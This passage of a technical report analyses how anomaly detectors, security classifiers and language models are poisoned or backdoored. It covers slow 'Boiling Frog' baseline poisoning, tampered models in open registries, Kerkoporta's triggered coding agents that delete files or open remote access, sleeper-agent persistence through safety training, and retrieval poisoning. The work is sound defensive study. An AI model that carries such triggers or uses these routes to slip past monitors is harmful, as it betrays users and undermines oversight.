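Here $n_u(v)$ is the number of the user's recent logons with that value, $N_u$ is the user's total number of logons and $K$ is the number of different values. Suppose an employee has logged on 200 times and $K$ is 10. An address used for half of those logons scores 0.7, and one never seen before scores 5.3. If an intruder logs on 20 times from the new address without causing an alert, its score falls to 2.4, because the detector now counts those logons as part of the account's normal behaviour.

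If an intruder is already active when the monitor starts learning, the monitor learns the intruder's activity as normal from the beginning. The framework therefore also compares users with others in the same role, measuring how far each user's behaviour is from the group's median, which a few compromised accounts can hardly move. This can expose an account that has behaved unusually since recording began, but not an intruder who behaves like a typical colleague.

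New employees have too little history for a reliable baseline, so the framework draws theirs toward the average of their group:

$$\tilde b_u = \frac{n_u}{n_u + \kappa}\, b_u + \frac{\kappa}{n_u + \kappa}\, b_{\text{group}}$$

where $n_u$ is the number of logons and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\kappa = 20$, a user who has opened eight applications in five logons, in a group that averages three applications, gets a baseline of four. After 180 logons the baseline is 7.5. The group's norm thus restrains an intruder in a quiet account at first, but the intruder can weaken the restraint by generating more activity. The framework also ignores the novelty of addresses and devices until an account has some history, which prevents false alarms about new staff but would also hide an intruder who arrives in that period.

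### How far an attacker can move an average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much activity an attacker needs to shift a simple baseline. Their detector represents each event as a point $x$ and keeps the average $c$ of the $n$ points it has learned from. It flags an event that is farther than a radius $r$ from this centre:

$$\lVert x - c \rVert > r$$

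The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious event outside that radius. The detector must also accept each poisoned event, so the most effective choice is the boundary point in the direction of the malicious event, $x = c + r a$, where $a$ is the unit vector from $c$ toward that event.

If the detector never forgets, attack point number $k$ joins an average of $n + k$ points and moves the centre by $r/(n+k)$. After $i$ points, the total movement is

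$$r \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \approx r \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Each poisoned point moves the centre less than the one before. Moving the centre by three radii takes $n(e^3 - 1)$ poisoned points, where $n$ is the number of points the detector started with. If it started with 1,000, the attacker needs about 19,000.

A detector that forgets gives every new point the same weight, $1/n$, and shrinks the weight of everything older:

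$$c_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)c + \frac{1}{n}(c + r a) = c + \frac{r}{n}\,a$$

Now $i$ points move the centre by $ri/n$, and three radii take only 3,000 points.

Forgetting also lets the detector follow legitimate change. Suppose a company reorganises its systems, all its activity moves to a new location in this space, and the detector learns from every event. With $n = 1{,}000$, a detector that never forgets needs 9,000 events to move its centre 90% of the way there, while one with fixed weights needs about 2,300. Raising $n$ in the second detector slows the attacker but also slows this adjustment. Doubling it doubles the number of points the attacker needs, to 6,000, and the company's wait, to about 4,600 events.

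Kloft and Laskov tried a different way of discarding old data, in which each new point replaces the most similar old one. They expected this to preserve more of the original variety and make the attack harder, but the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. They tested this in a laboratory on recorded real web requests and 20 kinds of attack, with a detector that held 250 requests. The attacker, who knew both the detector and its data, needed to replace at most 35% of the requests, or about 88, before the detector accepted the attack.

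So far the attacker has supplied every new point. If honest users supply the rest, they pull the centre back. With a share $\nu$ of the points, the attacker pushes the centre by an average of $\nu r/n$ per event. Honest points around the original centre pull it back by $(1-\nu)/n$ times the distance $d$ it has already moved. The two effects balance at

$$d = r\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack continues. Moving it three radii requires 75% of the traffic. This supports Bursztein's advice to limit each group's share of the training data.

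The balance fails if the centre moves so far that the detector starts rejecting honest events, because rejected events no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds the limit, the operator restores an earlier model and stops the updates. With a limit of 1%, an attacker who has 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.06 radii.

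These limits are much more reassuring for a busy web server than for a single account. An intruder who takes over a rarely used account may produce most of the account's activity, and the owner may not be there to notice false alarms.

### Three weeks of extra traffic

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied gradual poisoning of a detector for large networks. They used 2004 traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. Abilene was not a cloud, but cloud providers also have to watch for floods of traffic between sites.

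The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Traffic on many links rises and falls together, so four patterns captured most of the variation across Abilene's links. The detector treats variation along these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much remains:

$$\big\lVert (I - VV^{\top})(x - c) \big\rVert^2 > Q$$

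Here $x$ lists the traffic on each link over five minutes, $c$ is the average, the columns of $V$ are the normal patterns, and $Q$ is the alarm threshold. The operator retrains the detector every week.

Before flooding a victim with traffic along a particular route, the attacker sends extra traffic of varying volume along it. PCA fits its normal patterns to variation in the traffic, so those patterns start to include the route. Less of the later flood then falls outside them, and it may not cause an alarm.

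Without poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of the simulated floods. An attacker who knew the present and future traffic on every link could raise this to 38% by adding 10% to the average traffic on the affected links. The researchers consider such knowledge unrealistic. In their preliminary results from 2008, an attacker who saw only the traffic at the point of entry still raised the miss rate to 24% with the same 10% increase. Adding 30% let a fully informed attacker escape detection more than 90% of the time, but so much extra traffic would probably attract attention.

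An attacker can avoid that by starting with a little extra traffic and adding more each week. The researchers call this a Boiling Frog attack. In their scenario, the operator removed all detected anomalies before each retraining, but the small early additions raised too few alarms to be removed. They shifted the model slightly, which made the next week's larger addition look normal too. In the preliminary results, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks of 5% weekly increases. Nelson later compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%, and found that the slower schedules took many more weeks but were harder to notice.

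Rubinstein and colleagues tested the gradual attack on simulated traffic that had the same general pattern every week. Abilene's real traffic changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week, even without an attacker. The simulated traffic should have been easy for the detector, which makes its failure more worrying. But the test does not show how quickly the attack would work on traffic that changes as real traffic does.

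Their alternative, Antidote, replaces the usual measure of variation, the standard deviation, with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i \big|\, r_i - \operatorname{median}_j(r_j) \,\big|$$

For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 40 but the MAD stays at 1. An attacker has to control half the values to move the MAD as far as they like. Antidote looks for patterns with a large MAD and also sets its alarm threshold from medians.

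Antidote performed about as well as the original detector on clean traffic. With moderate poisoning, the original performed close to random guessing, while Antidote lost little accuracy and protected nearly all routes. But the median is little affected by a minority of unusual values, whether they come from attackers or legitimate users. If a company moves a third of its traffic to a new route, such a detector may be slow to adapt.

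### Ordinary change in cloud logs

How much this slowness matters depends on how fast normal activity changes. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured this for cloud programs in *CAShift*. They ran web applications on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, and recorded the programs' system calls (requests to the operating system). The data contains 27,000 normal recordings, made with simulated users, and 20 kinds of attack.

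Most detectors worked well when the software stayed the same, with F1 scores above 0.9 on average. Yu and colleagues then changed the application, its version or the underlying container software, which keeps programs separate. The F1 scores fell by 17% on average and by up to 34%.

The size of the ordinary changes helps to explain this. The share of any one system call differed by at most 4.7 percentage points between normal and attack recordings. Upgrading the container software, without any attack, changed some shares by more than 30 points. A detector that looks only for large departures from the baseline would therefore rate the upgrade as far more anomalous than the attacks.

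Retraining on recordings from the changed systems improved F1 by up to 27%. Yu and colleagues warn that new logs may contain attacks, so someone has to label them first. There is too much data to label it all, and three of their four methods choose samples using the model's uncertainty or errors. This saves work but, as with the network detectors, may also select poisoned samples. The experiments measure recovery from ordinary change, not resistance to deliberate poisoning.

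### Events that nobody flags

Ghantasala and colleagues try to keep attackers out of the baseline by excluding every flagged event until someone has resolved it. Events that an expert considers harmless go back in, while confirmed attacks stay out permanently and become labeled examples.

Quarantine works only if the activity looks unusual, as with the drift detectors that send unfamiliar malware to analysts. An event that causes no alert goes straight into the baseline. Ghantasala and colleagues acknowledge this, and the Boiling Frog attack exploits the same weakness. A slow attacker's activity may even enter the baseline more easily than a company's legitimate changes, because a sudden legitimate change causes alerts and stays out until someone approves it.

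The researchers' test suggests that many events would escape quarantine. They used logons from a Los Alamos National Laboratory network, where a "red team" had broken into accounts as an exercise. Each test item was one user's activity on one day. The detector flagged 7 of the 60 user-days with red-team activity, so its quarantine rule would have let the other 53 into later baselines. Its AUC was 0.73, slightly below the 0.76 of two much simpler methods. The researchers therefore do not claim that the framework detects attacks better than existing approaches.

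They also added synthetic attacks to the real logons. The anomaly score separated repeated password guessing from normal activity with an AUC of 0.97, but its AUC was only 0.64 for slow attacks consisting of a few logons to unfamiliar machines at night. Slow intruders' activity is therefore the most likely to enter the baseline. Neither the red team's attacks nor the synthetic ones were designed to shift the baseline, so the test does not measure resistance to poisoning.

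A longer baseline period would make each event count for less, but it may weaken detection. In the Los Alamos test, the AUC was 0.78 with a seven-day period and 0.70 with a 21-day period. The test had only 60 positive cases, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

A poisoned baseline can also affect downstream systems. The framework allows a cloud service to use the anomaly score when deciding whether to accept a logon or ask for stronger proof of identity. An intruder whose activity the baseline treats as normal would face fewer of these checks. The framework also trains a second classifier to name the type of attack, using only flagged events that experts have labeled. Activity that the baseline has absorbed isn't flagged, so the classifier gets no examples of it.

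Ghantasala and colleagues suggest watching for shifts in the anomaly scores from one period to the next. A slow attacker could also evade this check by keeping each shift small. Comparing current activity with a baseline from several months ago would make gradual changes easier to see, but it would also show every legitimate change since then, and an analyst would have to separate those from the attack.

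## Tampered datasets and models in cloud storage, and the systems built on them

Most of the attackers described so far submit files, traffic or reports and depend on someone else to collect them. An attacker who can write to a company's stored data or models can tamper with them directly. If the attacker can write to a training dataset, they can change its labels, so the limits that make clean-label poisoning difficult no longer apply. Spelter and colleagues assumed this kind of access when they poisoned intrusion detectors. An attacker who can write to a finished model can alter it without the training data.

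Companies often keep datasets and models in cloud storage. MITRE lists container registries, model repositories and object stores (services that hold files of any kind) among the places attackers commonly search for AI material. It also warns that intruders may move from elsewhere in a network to model registries and training pipelines.

### Models in open container registries

A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, which may include a trained model. Companies keep their images in a registry, and servers download them from there. Oliveira and Fiser's *Silent Sabotage* describes a Trend Micro search that found 8,817 registries that should have been private but could be accessed without a password.

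In 6,259 of these, or 71%, the server's responses suggested that anyone could also upload images. The two researchers did not try uploading any, but an independent researcher uploaded harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%, so the estimate is plausible.

Oliveira and Fiser analysed 3,579 registries closely and found 1,453 different AI models inside the images, almost half of them in the common ONNX format. They do not report how many were in registries that accepted uploads. PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, a copy of MITRE's record of the case (AML.CS0028), adds that the researchers downloaded more than 20,000 images. Some registries ran on cloud providers' machines and others on the owners' own. The models recognised faces, IDs and objects or processed text. The record mentions no malware classifier or intrusion detector.

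The attack works because servers find an image by its name and a tag, such as a version number, and the registry's owner can usually attach the same tag to a new image. Without breaking into the server that runs the model, an attacker can download an image, change the model inside it and upload the result under the original name and tag. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Container Registry*, both human users and automated deployment systems may then fetch the altered image.

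### Demonstration or attack

Oliveira and Fiser demonstrated the attack in a mock-up they had built. They altered an ONNX model and uploaded it, assuming that the attacker had already found the registry. They describe thousands of drivers receiving false traffic fines as a hypothetical scenario. Some of the exposed registries did belong to companies selling traffic and face-recognition systems to cities. The researchers say they found the weaknesses before any attacker exploited them, but this is hard to establish for more than 6,000 writable registries, especially where nobody had switched on access logs.

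Trend Micro nevertheless announced the case as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack". It was also model poisoning rather than data poisoning, because the researchers changed the parameters of a finished model, not its training data. PromptRiskDB lists the technique as "demonstrated" and dates the case to 26 September 2023. The counts must come from a later scan, because Oliveira and Fiser compare their findings with those from 2023.

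The demonstration shows that the route exists but provides little evidence of the damage. Oliveira and Fiser give no figures for the altered model's accuracy or number of wrong answers. Changing a few parameters at random might break a model, which its owner would notice. A useful backdoor requires more precise changes.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons is enough to plant a backdoor in a capable language model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks by running commands. The technique, called Lazarus in Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), needs no retraining. It would therefore suit an attacker who has found a writable registry but has neither training data nor much computing power. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can detect the edits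 because the altered parameters look anomalous.

### Microsoft's experiments on coding agents

Two days later, on 12 November 2026, Microsoft published a second piece of research, on attacks through training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which describes detailed laboratory experiments.

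A coding agent is a language model inside a program called a harness. The model reads files and sends the harness commands to run, usually with the user's privileges. In Kerkoporta, the attacker fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on new examples) and publishes the result as an improved version. A user downloads it and gives it an ordinary task. If the model reads a file containing the trigger, it sends the harness the attacker's command. The researchers tested commands that deleted the project's files, sent the user's commands to the attacker or opened the computer to remote control.

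They started with about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks and added poisoned versions of some of them. For every poisoned version they also added a matching clean one, so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger and not to its surroundings. They state the amount of poison relative to the original tasks. If $\rho$ is that ratio and each poisoned sample has one clean partner, the poisoning rate as a share of all training data is

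$$\frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

Their two main settings of 25% and 50% are therefore poisoning rates of about 17% and 25%, or 600 and 1,200 poisoned samples.

At both rates, the backdoor worked in at least 86% of trials on tasks like those in training. On five real software projects that the model had not seen, its average success rate was between 33% and 63% at the lower rate and between 84% and 95% at the higher one. With a poisoning rate of about 8% or less, the backdoor never worked on the unseen projects. Testing a model only on familiar tasks would therefore give a defender or an attacker a poor idea of how it behaves elsewhere.

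These rates are far higher than those that planted backdoors in malware classifiers. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* argues that what matters is the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, and cites a 2025 study in which about 20 among 450,000 were enough to poison code models. Kerkoporta used about 240 and still failed on unseen projects. The number needed evidently depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Writing one insecure line when a trigger appears is simpler than interrupting a long task to run a command and then resuming it.

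The poisoned samples also had to include written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. Without it, the attack's success rate on unseen projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. Defenders could therefore monitor the model's reasoning for this acknowledgement, though that may not keep working. Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

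### Further training that left the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at ordinary tasks, which might have put users off. The researchers therefore added a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded successful attempts at clean tasks. The table shows average percentage scores on two coding benchmarks before and after each stage.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
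|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| | Poisoned | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion parameters | Original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| | Poisoned | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

The extra training hardly changed the attack success rate. Counting all runs, it also restored almost none of the larger model's lost performance. Syros and colleagues write that it recovered most or all of the lost performance, but for the larger model that is true only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. The smaller model beat its original score on one benchmark. The comparison favors the poisoned model, though, because the original had no reinforcement learning on these tasks and might have improved as much or more with it.

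The researchers could also restrict the backdoor to one harness by training the model to respond to the trigger only when the harness offered a particular tool. The attack worked in 63% of trials on the smaller model and 95% on the larger when the tool was present, but never without the tool or in a different harness. Like backdoors that protect a single malware family, this one is hard to find by testing, because testers can present the right trigger and still see no effect.

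The most relevant result for security models is that training on good behaviour didn't remove the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues found the same with a Windows malware classifier. The attack itself applies less directly to these models. A malware classifier returns a verdict and runs no commands, so a backdoor in it can hide an attack but can't carry one out. The classifier also has no written reasoning to poison or monitor. An AI agent with permission to change a company's cloud settings would be much more like the systems in the experiment.

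The attacker in Kerkoporta also has more control than someone who tampers with a stored dataset. The attacker chooses the training method, including which parts of each example the model learns to reproduce, and can test the model before publishing it. Someone who only alters the data has to guess what the victim will do with it. The figures in the table therefore apply better to a malicious publisher than to an intruder in a company's storage.

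### How later models inherit a backdoor

Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most download a base model and either fine-tune it or train only a small classifier on top of it. The first experiments on backdoors inherited from a base model dealt with image recognition. In 2019, Yao, Li and colleagues described "latent" backdoors, which an attacker hides in a base model to target a class that the model doesn't yet recognise. The backdoor does nothing until someone adapts the model to recognise that class.

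BadEncoder, which Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2021, targeted encoders. An encoder $e$ turns an image into a row of numbers, and other people train their own classifiers $g$ on those numbers. The attacker picks a reference image $r$ of the wanted class and trains the encoder to give images with the trigger nearly the same numbers as $r$:

$$e(x \oplus \tau) \approx e(r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g\big(e(x \oplus \tau)\big) \approx g\big(e(r)\big)$$

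The second half follows for any $g$ whose output doesn't change sharply near $e(r)$. A developer could therefore train $g$ on clean data and still get a classifier that puts every image with the trigger in the attacker's class, as long as the classifier labels $r$ correctly.

If the developer fine-tunes the whole model, the backdoor might be expected to fade. A single neuron shows why it may not. Suppose the neuron's output is $h(x) = \max(0,\, w \cdot x - b)$ and only inputs with the trigger make $w \cdot x$ larger than $b$. On clean data the output is always zero, and a small change in $w$ leaves it at zero, so the training loss $L$ does not depend on $w$. A training step of size $\eta$ then gives

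$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = w - 0 = w$$

Clean samples don't change this neuron, however many the developer uses. In real backdoors, the neurons also respond a little to clean inputs, and fine-tuning can change the layers after them. But the calculation still explains why clean data is a weak remedy, since it contains no examples of the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

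Experiments on language models support this. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained models with hidden triggers and then applied several kinds of safety training, which failed to remove the triggers, according to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poisoning during pretraining, the earliest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of general text. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of that text, trained models of three sizes from scratch and then turned each into a command-running agent using only clean data. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command in about 92% of trials with the trigger. The attack grew stronger with model size, and some attacks still succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%.

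Those rates are small shares of an enormous amount of text. According to Syros and colleagues, 0.1% meant about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in 500,000 invented documents, and the lowest rate meant 2,500 documents. Someone who can post on public websites might manage to post 2,500 documents but probably not 500,000. The test used a single fixed command and tasks that the agent completed in one step, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive in the long tasks that Kerkoporta used.

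A fault spreads further when people copy or combine the files that contain it. Many developers publish LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites 2024 research in which backdoored adapters spread as people merged them with others and uploaded the results.

All these attacks took place in laboratories, and none involved a base model that a security vendor used. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues' malware classifier, but they planted the backdoor and retrained the same network themselves. Nobody in these studies built several security products on one backdoored model and measured how many inherited the backdoor.

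### Training a smaller model on a larger one's answers

Developers also use distillation to pass on what a model has learned. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and a smaller "student" model learns to give the same answers. This should give the student some protection from a poisoned teacher, because it receives the teacher's text but not its parameters, and the developer can read that text and remove anything suspicious.

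Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this protection can fail, and named the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a teacher model is instructed to love cats, for example, and then continues sequences of numbers. The numbers never mention cats, but a student model trained on them sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Researchers have observed this in several OpenAI models and in smaller open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

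The effect has an important condition. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, it appeared when the teacher and student had the same base model, or at least had started from the same parameters, and generally failed otherwise. They also proved a result that explains why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared base model and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher, so that $\delta$ contains everything the teacher learned afterwards. Let $J$ describe how the base model's outputs on some input change when each parameter changes. For a small $\delta$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

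$$\Delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. For example, in a model with two parameters, where $J = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (0.3, 0.1)$, the outputs differ by 0.5, the student moves by $\eta \times (0.5, 1.0)$, and $\delta \cdot \Delta$ is $0.25\eta$. A student with a different base has a different $J$. If its $J$ were $(1, -4)$ and the outputs again differed by 0.5, it would move by $\eta \times (0.5, -2.0)$, and $\delta \cdot \Delta$ would be $-0.05\eta$, meaning the student would move slightly away from the teacher.

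The same formula suggests that a well-hidden backdoor may be hard to pass on in this way. If the backdoor has no effect on clean inputs, it adds nothing to $J\delta$ for those inputs, so a student trained only on clean questions would not learn it. The same property protects the backdoor from clean fine-tuning. Some transfer is possible because real backdoors do leave traces in a model's ordinary answers, as detectors such as MNTD have shown. If the questions contain the trigger, the student can learn the teacher's bad answers directly.

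Newer work leaves the size of the danger uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a particular way of training the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the effect can be broader than Cloud and colleagues described. Training a student on unrelated numbers from a teacher often made it more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own. Both studies looked at preferences, such as a favourite animal or colour, in general language models, and neither tested hidden triggers in detectors of malware or intrusions. For a security company, a student with a different base model from its teacher is the safer choice, and reading the training text can't rule out every kind of inherited trait.

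### Two detectors that fail together

Companies often run two detectors so that one catches what the other misses. If each misses 5% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

or 0.25%. Of 10,000 attacks, 25 get through.

Now suppose that both vendors fine-tuned the same backdoored base model, and that each detector misses 98% of attacks with the trigger. The two failures have one cause, so multiplying the rates is no longer justified. But even if the detectors differed as much as these rates allow, the share that both miss could not be lower than

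$$0.98 + 0.98 - 1 = 0.96$$

An attacker who uses the trigger 10,000 times gets at least 9,600 attacks past both. The second detector adds almost nothing.

An ordinary comparison of the products would not reveal this, because the pair would still miss 0.25% of attacks without the trigger. If 100 of 10,000 attacks had the trigger, the pair would miss at least 96 of those and about 25 of the others, or roughly 121 in total. That is about five times as many as the customer would expect, and the customer would find out only after the attacks had happened.

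Far fewer attacks with the trigger get past both detectors if only one has the backdoor. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, both would miss 98% of 5%, or 4.9%, of these attacks. It therefore makes sense to ask vendors which base model and training data they use before buying a second product. Different brand names are poor evidence of independence, as the six VirusTotal engines with almost identical verdicts showed. Copied labels and joint training can also give separate detectors the same fault without a shared base model.

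### What hashes and signatures can prove

The most direct official guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI issued in May 2025 with partner agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, check it with hashes, sign trusted versions, restrict access and encrypt what they store. Oliveira and Fiser recommend similar measures for models. They did not measure how well any of these work, but readers can check each against the attacks above.

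A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single parameter in a model gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A server that pulls an image by its hash instead of its tag would reject the altered image in the registry attack. This only works if the attacker cannot also change the expected hash, so storing the hash in the same writable registry as the model offers little protection.

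A hash protects against tampering only if the downloaded file is checked against it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw from September 2026 that affected four major coding agents. Plugin marketplaces had used a hash to lock each plugin to a reviewed version. The agents requested that version but never checked that the code they received matched it. A deployment system that fetches models could have the same flaw.

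A digital signature solves the problem of storing the expected hash safely. The publisher signs the hash of a file $d$ with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature $\sigma$ with the matching public key. For a file $d'$ that arrives later,

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key},\, d',\, \sigma) = \text{valid} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d' = d$$

except with negligible probability, and assuming that the key is still secret. An attacker who can write to the registry but doesn't have the key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered model. The ONNX files that Oliveira and Fiser examined had no built-in check of this kind.

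The formula does not test whether $d$ was sound. Suppose an outsider uploads poisoned files on Monday, and a vendor adds them to its training data on Wednesday and signs the dataset on Friday. Every later check will succeed, because it only detects changes made after the signing, and the poisoned files were already in the dataset. If the vendor trains a model on this data and signs that too, its customers receive a backdoored model with a valid signature.

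This is why signing would stop the registry attack but not Kerkoporta, in which the publisher is the attacker and can sign anything. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes a trust standard for model files and recommends that hosting platforms enforce signing. That would help users avoid models altered after publication and identify the account behind a malicious one, but they would still not know whether an unfamiliar publisher is honest.

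Scanners for model files have a similar limit. They look for malicious code that runs when a program opens the file, which attackers have placed in models on public hubs. A backdoor in the parameters isn't code of this kind, so these scanners don't look for it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* argues that no file format or scanner can recognise such a backdoor, because it looks like any other capability until the trigger appears. That is a fair description of the scanners that check most downloads, but it is too strong as a general claim, since Microsoft's agents found anomalous parameters and other detectors have found traces of backdoors in malware classifiers.

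### Restricting access and going back to an earlier version

Of these measures, access control would have protected the exposed registries most, since a password and a private network would have kept outsiders away. Separate permissions help against intruders who get in anyway. If the account that trains models can read the dataset but not change it, stealing that account isn't enough to poison the data. Encryption protects a stored model from someone who copies the disk, but not from an attacker who downloads it through a registry that decrypts files for every visitor.

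Oliveira and Fiser also suggest tracking a model's accuracy, speed and distribution of answers, which may reveal clumsy tampering but not a well-made backdoor. They advise regularly retraining on trusted data and comparing the result with the model in use. This is more promising, as long as the comparison covers more than average performance, as it did with Spelter and colleagues' reference model.

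An owner who discovers tampering can go back to an earlier version. This is simple for a model altered in a registry, because the correct file is the last one with a valid hash. Poisoned training data is harder to undo. Suppose a vendor retrains a malware classifier every week, the poison entered the data in week 10, and analysts discover it in week 22. Every model since week 10 may have a backdoor. The last clean one dates from week 9, so it was not trained on the last 13 weeks of new malware. The vendor can use it as a stopgap while removing the poison and retraining, but only if it has kept the old models and dated copies of the data.

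Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help when the fault came with the base model, because all of the company's own versions are built from that model and may carry the same fault.

### Finding every affected system

The owner needs a provenance record, a history of what went into each dataset and model, to decide how far to go back and whom to warn. For a dataset, it should list each sample's source, the date it arrived and the origin of its label. For a model, it should give the hashes of the dataset and base model, the training code, any teacher or adapter, and the systems that received the finished model. A signature on the record shows who vouched for it, but not whether its entries are true.

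With such records, a company that finds a backdoor in model A can trace the systems derived from it. Suppose one team fine-tuned A to make B, another trained a smaller model C on A's answers, and a third used A's verdicts to label files for D. B, C, D and anything built on them are downstream of A. Searching for A's hash would find only exact copies, because a single training step changes the parameters and therefore the hash. The link from A to D is the easiest to lose, since D contains none of A's parameters and its developers may have recorded only that the files were "labelled automatically".

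A system's place on the tree makes it suspect but doesn't prove that it has the backdoor. B may have lost the backdoor during fine-tuning, and C may never have learned it, particularly if it has a different base model. Analysts can easily test each system if they have recovered the trigger. Without it, they have to use the uncertain detection methods for finished models or replace every suspect system, which is expensive.

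After a registry is tampered with, its owner also has to find out who downloaded the altered image before anyone noticed. The altered image had the same name and tag as the original, so a server's list of installed versions would look normal. The owner needs access logs that record the time and content hash of every download. Oliveira and Fiser list missing logs among the common faults in badly configured registries, so the owners of the registries most open to tampering may also be the least able to trace it.

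Tracing is even harder outside the company. A public model may have thousands of derivatives, and people who merge adapters or upload copies under new names often leave no record of the original. The publisher can post a warning but has no list of the people who need to see it. Customers of a security product can't tell on their own whether it is affected, because only the vendor knows which models and data it depends on. Contracts can require vendors to keep that information and to notify customers of a fault, and these terms are much easier to agree on before an incident.

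## Language models that read alerts and threat reports

Attackers need access to storage to tamper with stored data, but they can reach language models more easily, because these models learn from public web pages and often read public reports while in use. The assistants that security teams use can summarise alerts, classify events and look up what others have reported about a suspicious address or a group of attackers. Some also propose a response, such as blocking the address, or carry it out. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (2024), a research review, describes systems that extract information from free-text threat reports and store it in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that analysts can search.

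These assistants make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that models summarising threat reports were inconsistent and poorly calibrated: their confidence was a bad guide to whether they were right. Real reports often mention other groups and earlier attacks, which the models confuse with the attack in question. An error caused by an attacker may therefore look like an ordinary one.

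### Where false text can enter

False text can enter during pretraining, through the public web pages that supply much of the data, or during fine-tuning, through examples that an intruder or a dishonest supplier has altered. It can also enter during use, if the assistant searches a store of threat reports, past incidents or labeled traffic and adds what it finds to the question.

The search at run time is called retrieval. Software converts the question $q$ and each document $d$ in the store $\mathcal{D}$ into rows of numbers, compares them and selects the $k$ most similar documents. The model $f_\theta$ then produces the answer $y$ from the question and those documents:

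$$C = \underset{d \,\in\, \mathcal{D}}{\text{top-}k}\; \text{sim}(q, d), \qquad y = f_\theta(q, C)$$

Poisoning during pretraining or fine-tuning changes the parameters $\theta$, whereas corrupting the store changes only $C$, a related attack usually called retrieval poisoning. A planted document affects only the questions that retrieve it, but it works immediately, without retraining. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet. The attacker's passage repeats the question, which makes it a close match, and then gives a wrong answer.

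### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Pretraining datasets are so large that poisoning even 0.1% of one would take a huge amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

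They measured success by perplexity, which shows how hard a text is to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

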